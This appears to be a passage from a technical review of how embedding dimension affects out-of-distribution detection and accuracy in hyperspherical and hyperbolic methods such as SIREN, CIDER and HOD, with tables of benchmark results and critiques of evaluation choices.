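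The two terms can conflict. SIREN's loss pulls the embeddings of all horses towards one direction, regardless of the horses' size or position, but the box layer needs that information. The β sweep shows that this conflict can reduce detection accuracy, as mAP was 4.8 points lower at β = 2.5 than at β = 1.5.

A larger d might make the conflict worse. The branch's gradient passes through the head's first layer, which has d rows of weights, so at any moment it can change the features in at most d independent directions. At d = 16, only the detector's own losses act in at least 240 directions, but at d = 80 that number may be as low as 176.

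The evidence for this explanation is mixed. mAP was lowest at d = 32 and did not keep falling as d grew further. On BDD100K, SIREN matched the ordinary detector's mAP even with d = 64, so a higher-dimensional sphere doesn't always reduce accuracy. Stopping the gradient at the input of the projection head would be one way to test the explanation. Dimension could then no longer affect mAP, and the sweep would show how well spheres of different dimensions represent the same features.

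### Choosing d on noisy images

Du and colleagues analysed their settings on the noisy images because these differ from the actual OOD test data. This is sensible, since choosing settings on the test data would inflate the results. But a noisy photograph of a horse still shows a horse, so the images test how well the detector picks up changes in image quality rather than unknown classes. A detector that rejects them may even be less useful in practice, because it would also reject known objects in poor light or bad weather.

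The difference may explain why d = 8 did badly on the noisy images but not on MS-COCO. Noise probably changes the feature in ways that do not help separate the known classes, and a small head may discard those changes. An unknown animal differs from a horse partly in shape, which the head has to keep to separate horses from cows. The paper does not test this explanation either.

The noisy images predict results on MS-COCO better for some hyperparameters than for others. The Spearman correlation between the two AUROC rankings is 0.86 for the seven values of k and 0.49 for the six values of β, compared with 0.3 for d. In all three sweeps, the same value is best on the noisy images and on MS-COCO, but the sweeps are not independent evidence because they all include the same default configuration (d = 16, β = 1.5 and k = 10), which is the best in each.

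The best dimension also depends on the measure. On the noisy images, d = 16 is best by AUROC, but d = 80 is better by 0.2 points in FPR95, despite having the lowest AUROC on MS-COCO. The higher mAP at d = 16 is a better reason to choose 16 than this small difference is to choose 80.

Du and colleagues set d = 64 for BDD100K without reporting a separate sweep. The only support they give alongside the value is that 64 lies at the upper end of the range they call stable on PASCAL-VOC. The PASCAL-VOC results if anything favor d = 16, which had a higher AUROC on both OOD sets and a higher mAP than d = 64.

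SIREN may use a larger sphere for BDD100K (d = 64) than for PASCAL-VOC (d = 16) because BDD100K has about four times as many training images, and so more data to fill the sphere. The need to keep classes apart is a less plausible reason, since BDD100K has fewer classes. SIREN works well on BDD100K at d = 64, but without results for other dimensions we can't tell whether d = 16 would have worked as well.

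### Errors in the test images

Mistakes in the OOD test sets add further uncertainty. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked the OpenImages set from the VOS benchmark, which SIREN also uses. They ran a detector that recognises more than 500 classes and found known objects, such as cars, in 104 of 1,852 images (5.6%). These objects made up 12.75% of all detections by a network trained on PASCAL-VOC and 13.77% by one trained on BDD100K. When a detector correctly accepts one of these objects as known, the benchmark counts it as an error. Wu and colleagues estimate that these mistakes in the test set raised FPR95 by 9.85 points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K.

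These errors probably affect the level of the results more than the ranking of dimensions. Suppose that a share q of the supposed OOD detections are really known objects, and that they receive the same scores as other known objects. Comparing them with ID objects gives an AUROC of 50%, so the measured value is

(1 − q) × true AUROC + q × 50%.

With q = 12.75%, SIREN's AUROC of 74.93% on OpenImages would correspond to a true value of about 78.6%. Measured differences between dimensions would be about an eighth smaller than the true ones, but the dimensions would rank in the same order. The order could change if the misplaced objects are unusual, for example people who are only partly visible. The sweep also used MS-COCO, where the share of known objects may be different.

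Wu and colleagues found the opposite error in the ID test sets, where they estimate that 8.69% of the PASCAL-VOC images and 16.52% of the BDD100K images contain at least one object from an unknown class, such as a camel or a penguin. If the detector labels a camel as a horse and the OOD score then rejects it, the evaluation counts this correct rejection as an error. Accepting 95% of the supposed ID objects then requires a more lenient threshold, which lets more OOD objects through.

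Unusual members of known classes have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues removed outliers such as birds with rare shapes or colours, the KNN score's FPR95 for PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages fell from 53.8% to 44.7% on YOLO, a fast type of detector. They recommend reporting results both with and without these objects. The result with them included matters more in practice, because a detector should accept a bird even if it looks unusual.

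The rule for selecting boxes can matter even more. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proto-OOD* that SIREN's evaluation treats every box on an ID image as a known object, even if the box is wrong. They instead kept only the K most confident boxes per ID image, where K is the number of labelled objects in it, and report that this lowered SIREN's FPR95 by more than 30%. Even if this is a relative reduction, it would lower the original 64.77% on MS-COCO by at least 19 points, compared with a range of only seven points across dimensions on the noisy images.

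The rule has its own bias, though, because it removes the least confident boxes from ID images but not from OOD images, which makes the two groups easier to separate. Applying the same confidence threshold to both would be fairer and would not require knowing how many objects each image contains.

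## What do experiments on other models show about dimension and accuracy?

SIREN's sweep covers one detector trained on one dataset. Evidence from other models is less complete, because few studies measure both accuracy and OOD detection across dimensions. Comparing these studies requires knowing which part of each network assigns the class label, because that determines how the sphere dimension d can affect accuracy.

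### Where the class label comes from

In SIREN and CIDER, the classification layer takes the feature as input, not the embedding, so the embedding dimension can affect accuracy only through the training of the shared encoder.

Other networks classify on the sphere by choosing the prototype nearest to the embedding. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this for signals such as heartbeat recordings. In hyperbolic space, Kasarla and colleagues also choose the nearest prototype, while Gonzalez-Jimenez, Lionetti and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Metric Learning for Visual Outlier Detection*, draw boundaries between the classes. All three methods classify using only the embedding, so its dimension d directly limits their accuracy.

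| Method | What assigns the label | How d can affect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SIREN | Output layer on the 256-number feature | Through shared training only |
| CIDER | Linear classifier on the feature before the head | Through shared training only |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Nearest prototype on the sphere | Directly, and through training |
| Kasarla and colleagues | Nearest prototype in hyperbolic space | Directly, and through training |
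| Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues | Boundaries in hyperbolic space | Directly, and through training |

The direct limit on accuracy on a sphere depends on how far apart the prototypes can lie. If every pair of prototypes is at least θ apart, an embedding within θ/2 of its own prototype always gets the right label. The next table gives the largest possible θ for 10 and 100 classes.

| d | Largest θ, 10 classes | Largest θ, 100 classes |
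|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36° | 3.6° |
| 3 | 66° | At most 22° |
| 16 | 96.4° | At most 81° |
| 64 | 96.4° | 90° |
| 128 | 96.4° | 90.6° |

CIDER's CIFAR-10 embeddings were about 21° from their prototypes on average. With ten classes, the safe distance is 48° at d = 16 but only 18° on a circle. Every deviation on a circle also moves an embedding towards a neighbouring class, whereas in many dimensions a random deviation is mostly at right angles to the direction of any given neighbour. Nearest-prototype accuracy should therefore suffer badly in two or three dimensions and very little above 16, at least for up to 100 classes.

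### The habit of using 128 coordinates

Most papers on hyperspherical methods for image classifiers do not test how dimension affects accuracy. CIDER, PALM and the later prototype methods all set d = 128, which makes them easier to compare. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues also use 128 in their main experiments. Kasarla and colleagues normally use 64, "following the literature", and switch to 128 to compare their method with CIDER and PALM.

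Lunardi and colleagues follow the same convention on a much larger set of tasks. They took 158 datasets from two time-series archives, trained a network on each in turn, and used the other datasets as OOD data. Their method, HyperTF, analyses each signal both as a sequence over time and as a set of frequencies. It maps each representation to a sphere with 128 coordinates and picks the class whose prototype has the highest average cosine with the two embeddings. Every competing method also uses 128 coordinates, as does every version of HyperTF in the ablation study, which adds the method's parts one at a time.

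Results in these experiments still varied considerably while d stayed the same. On the archive of single-channel signals, the F1 score for the known classes, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 67.5% to 82.5% depending on the training method. On the multichannel archive, replacing an ordinary classifier with one based on cosines to prototypes cut the KNN score's FPR95 on near-OOD data from 20.7% to 11.6%. A sphere can therefore help detection without a reduction in dimension, which fits the evidence from SIREN that most of its gain does not depend on a very small d.

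HyperTF's OOD score uses the 128-dimensional time and frequency embeddings joined end to end, so its scoring space has 256 dimensions. Adding the frequency branch lowered FPR95 on near-OOD data from 10.2% to 9.0% with KNN but raised it from 5.9% to 6.9% with the Mahalanobis score on normalised embeddings. The extra dimensions may not explain that rise, because the second branch also adds new information and a new loss. A further loss that aligned the two embeddings brought the Mahalanobis figure back down to 6.2%.

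### Training without a projection head

Koromilas and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of accuracy between a low-dimensional and a high-dimensional sphere. They trained image classifiers with a supervised contrastive loss, once with a projection head and once without. On ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 encoder, which produces a feature with 2,048 coordinates. The head reduced the feature to 128 coordinates. Without the head, the loss acted on the normalised 2,048-coordinate feature.

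They then classified the images in two ways. The fixed-prototype classifier picks the class whose average embedding is nearest on the sphere. On ImageNet, its input has 128 dimensions with the head and 2,048 without it. The linear classifier uses the encoder's feature in both cases, so its input always has 2,048 dimensions. Comparing the two classifiers can separate the direct effect of dimension from its effect through training.

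The table shows accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-1K contains all 1,000. The last row is for NTCE, one of two losses the paper proposes. NTCE learns its prototypes directly on the encoder's normalised feature.

| Training | Classifier | Coordinates it reads on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
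| Contrastive, with head | Fixed prototypes | 128 | 95.0 | 73.9 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| Contrastive, with head | Linear | 2,048 | 95.0 | 73.9 | 84.8 | 75.1 |
| Contrastive, no head | Fixed prototypes | 2,048 | 95.0 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 70.1 |
| Contrastive, no head | Linear | 2,048 | 95.0 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| NTCE, no head | Learned prototypes | 2,048 | 94.7 | 72.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |

Removing the head made no difference on CIFAR-10 but reduced fixed-prototype accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on ImageNet-100 and 5.0 on ImageNet-1K. The linear classifier lost only 0.7 points on ImageNet-100, so the consistent drop of more than two points that Koromilas and colleagues describe outside CIFAR-10 holds only for fixed prototypes. The drop on CIFAR-100 is unlikely to be chance, because accuracy with their other loss functions had standard deviations below 0.3 points over five runs on that dataset.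 They do not report repeated runs for ImageNet.

These experiments suggest that the head helps mainly as a bottleneck. The simplex for 100 classes spans only 99 dimensions, and it may be easier to learn in 128 dimensions than in 2,048, where many more directions are irrelevant.

The results do not fit well with the explanation that the head helps by making the simplex easier to find. A simplex of ten classes needs nine dimensions, and the ResNet-18 used for CIFAR produces 512-dimensional features, so CIFAR-10 has the largest share of irrelevant directions. The head brought no gain there, although accuracy was already so high that a gain would be hard to see. The simplex for the 1,000 ImageNet classes needs 999 dimensions, so it fits in 2,048 dimensions but not in 128. The explanation therefore predicts the smallest gain on ImageNet-1K, but the gain there was the largest.

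NTCE's results also count against the bottleneck explanation. It trains on the full 2,048-coordinate sphere without a head and reaches 76.7% on ImageNet-1K, higher than the contrastive network with its 128-coordinate head. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the contrastive networks also trained on more heavily altered images, but it does show that a 2,048-coordinate sphere need not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-100, however, NTCE only matched the fixed prototypes of the contrastive network without a head.

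Removing the head lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-1K by 4.1 points, compared with 5.0 for fixed prototypes, even though the linear classifier takes 2,048 inputs with or without the head. This suggests that most of the loss arises while the encoder trains and has little to do with the number of inputs to the classifier.

Removing the head changes the dimension, but it also removes trainable layers and applies the loss directly to the encoder's feature. This could hurt accuracy if classification benefits from some of the features that Xue and colleagues found before the head but not after it. Keeping the head's layers and changing only the number of outputs, to 32, 64, 512 or 2,048, would test the bottleneck explanation. Koromilas and colleagues compare only training with a head and training without one.

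The comparison within the network that has a head is more informative about d. On ImageNet-1K, fixed prototypes with 128 coordinates were exactly as accurate as a linear classifier with 2,048, and on ImageNet-100 they were two points more accurate. A nearest-prototype classifier can therefore handle 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions with no measurable loss of accuracy, even though that many classes cannot form a simplex there. The paper's theory does not predict this, because it assumes that the simplex fits.

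Networks may not use all the dimensions they have. Koromilas and colleagues measured the effective rank of the class means, which estimates how many directions the means spread over. On CIFAR-100, the effective rank was 66.7 for the contrastive network and 99.0, the ideal value, for NTCE, but the contrastive network was one point more accurate. Spreading the class means over more directions did not by itself improve classification, and none of these experiments tested whether it helps detect unknown classes.

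### Hyperbolic embeddings at low dimension

Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues varied the dimension and measured out-of-distribution detection. They argue that hyperbolic space makes better use of a few dimensions than ordinary space does, which would suit devices with little memory.

The geometric reason is that hyperbolic distances grow quickly away from the centre, which leaves more room between classes. Suppose ten prototypes are evenly spaced around a circle. In a flat plane, neighbouring prototypes are 31% as far apart as opposite ones. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, they are 77% as far apart if the circle has radius 5. With 100 prototypes, the figures are 3% and 32%.

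The method, HOD, uses a supervised contrastive loss with hyperbolic distance instead of cosine similarity, and scores inputs by KNN with the same distance. The table shows average FPR95 in per cent with a ResNet-18 at d = 128. NPOS is an earlier method that creates artificial outliers for training.

| ID data | Classes | HOD | CIDER | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 22.5 |
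| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 28.5 | 54.2 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 31.8 | 42.1 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-200, without OpenImage-O | 200 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 40.7 |

HOD's improvement on CIFAR-100 is very large, but its improvement on ImageNet-200 depends on a doubtful result. In all three runs, HOD rejected every image in OpenImage-O, one of the five OOD datasets, at the usual threshold. Its FPR95 on the other four was between 20% and 66%, so a perfect result on a varied collection of photographs is more likely an error than a real success. Without OpenImage-O, HOD's advantage over NPOS shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.0.

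Distance from the centre, which a sphere discards, does not by itself explain HOD's results. To choose a score, the researchers tested a network trained contrastively on CIFAR-10 against three OOD datasets. Its average FPR95 was 46.1% using distance from the centre and 8.2% using KNN. Most of the useful information was in an image's position relative to the training images.

To test low dimensions, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues compared HOD with NPOS at d = 64, 16, 3 and 2, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and three runs each. They report that HOD detects OOD images better at low dimensions and is robust to the reduction. They show FPR95 and AUROC only in box plots, without stating the values, and do not report accuracy on the known classes. Accuracy matters because HOD's classifier works on the embedding, so a network with a two-coordinate embedding might detect unfamiliar images well but still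 confuse known classes, such as cats and dogs.

Using CIFAR-10 also makes the test less informative. Its ten classes can form a simplex on a sphere with 16 or 64 coordinates, so crowding should appear only with 2 or 3. The researchers describe CIFAR-10's classes as flat in structure, whereas the usual argument for hyperbolic space is that it represents hierarchies well. CIFAR-100 would have been a harder test because it has more classes and groups them into superclasses.

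Comparing the two geometries at the same d can also be unfair. If NPOS scales its embeddings to unit length, as hyperspherical methods do, they have one degree of freedom at d = 2, while HOD's have two. Part of HOD's advantage at d = 2 could come from this extra degree of freedom. The difference matters much less at d = 16, where NPOS has 15 degrees of freedom and HOD has 16.

### Hierarchy scores from 8 to 256 dimensions

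Kasarla and colleagues tested a wider range of dimensions, but they measured how well the distances between class prototypes match the number of steps between classes in a hierarchy. In their tree for CIFAR-100, leopard and tiger are two steps apart, through the category of large carnivores, while leopard and tulip are four steps apart.

Two measures show how accurate the embeddings are. Distortion is the average relative error in the distances, so a distortion of 0.05 means that a distance of 4 is typically off by 0.2. The hierarchy score (MAP) measures whether points next to each other in the tree are also nearest to each other in the embedding space, and a perfect score is 1. This MAP is unrelated to the mAP used for object detectors.

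| d | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy score | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Distortion | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The hierarchy score barely changes, and distortion improves little above 16 dimensions. Kasarla and colleagues call their approach highly stable, with a small preference for 64 dimensions. They compute the prototypes from the tree alone, before training the network on images, so the table shows only that a few dimensions are enough to represent the tree. It does not measure how well a network places images around the prototypes or rejects unknown images.

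Their comparison of three ways to arrange the prototypes suggests that distortion predicts both poorly. All three networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and used the largest softmax probability as the OOD score.

| Prototype arrangement | Distortion | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré embeddings | 0.714 | 61.2% | 50.50% | 83.48% |
| Hyperbolic entailment cones | 0.172 | 52.1% | 53.18% | 81.92% |
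| Balanced embeddings (their method) | 0.026 | 73.4% | 49.46% | 82.43% |

The Poincaré embeddings have about 27 times the distortion of the balanced ones, but their FPR95 is only one point worse and their AUROC is one point better. They also classify better than the entailment cones despite having four times the distortion. If differences in distortion this large do not predict detection or accuracy, the much smaller change between 8 and 256 dimensions is unlikely to predict them either.

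The same paper reports detection results at two dimensions, both for CIFAR-100 with a KNN score. The standard network, with 64-dimensional prototypes, had an FPR95 of 44.0% and a near-OOD AUROC of 78.8%. The network used for the comparison with CIDER, with 128-dimensional prototypes, had an FPR95 of 35.8% and a near-OOD AUROC of 78.5%. The second network also had an added projection layer, so these results cannot establish that more dimensions help with far-OOD data and make no difference to near-OOD data.

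When Kasarla and colleagues swept the curvature of the space, they found that reducing it from 1 to 0.75 lowered accuracy only from 73.2% to 71.9% but raised FPR95 from 49.5% to 75.0%. Accuracy alone would have given little reason to prefer one curvature to the other. The same could happen with d, so detection needs to be tested separately.

### Does the best dimension follow the number of classes or the amount of data?

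The number of classes C does not reliably predict the best dimension. A natural rule would be to use C − 1 dimensions, just enough for a simplex. For PASCAL-VOC this gives 19, close to the 16 that did best in SIREN's sweep. But it gives 999 for ImageNet-1K, where fixed prototypes lost nothing with 128. For BDD100K it gives only nine. SIREN works well there with 64, although nobody has reported whether nine would work too.

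Results from the subspace method of Ghosal and colleagues are also evidence against a rule based on class count. The method selected about 85, 102 and 717 coordinates per class for three networks that all had 100 classes. The largest number was for ImageNet images and the other two were for CIFAR-100, so the type or amount of data may matter more than the number of classes.

SIREN's settings offer very little evidence for a rule based on dataset size. The ratios are similar, at about 1,030 training images per dimension for PASCAL-VOC and 1,090 for BDD100K, but these are only two datasets, and only the value for PASCAL-VOC came from a reported sweep. At the same ratio, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 would both need about 47 dimensions and ImageNet-1K more than 1,100. The ImageNet-1K results do not support the rule, at least for accuracy, since 128 coordinates were enough.

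The existing results therefore support neither rule. They also cannot separate the two explanations, because the datasets differ at once in number of classes, number of images and type of image. CIFAR-100 would allow a cleaner test, which would compare training on 20 of its classes with 500 images each against training on all 100 classes with 100 images each, so that both use 10,000 images. If the best d for detection differed between the two, the number of classes would be the likely reason. If it stayed the same but rose when all 50,000 images were used, the likely reason would be the amount of data. The 158 time-series datasets could then show whether the pattern holds outside images. The benchmark already trains a separate network on each dataset, so it would only need to repeat the training at several values of d.
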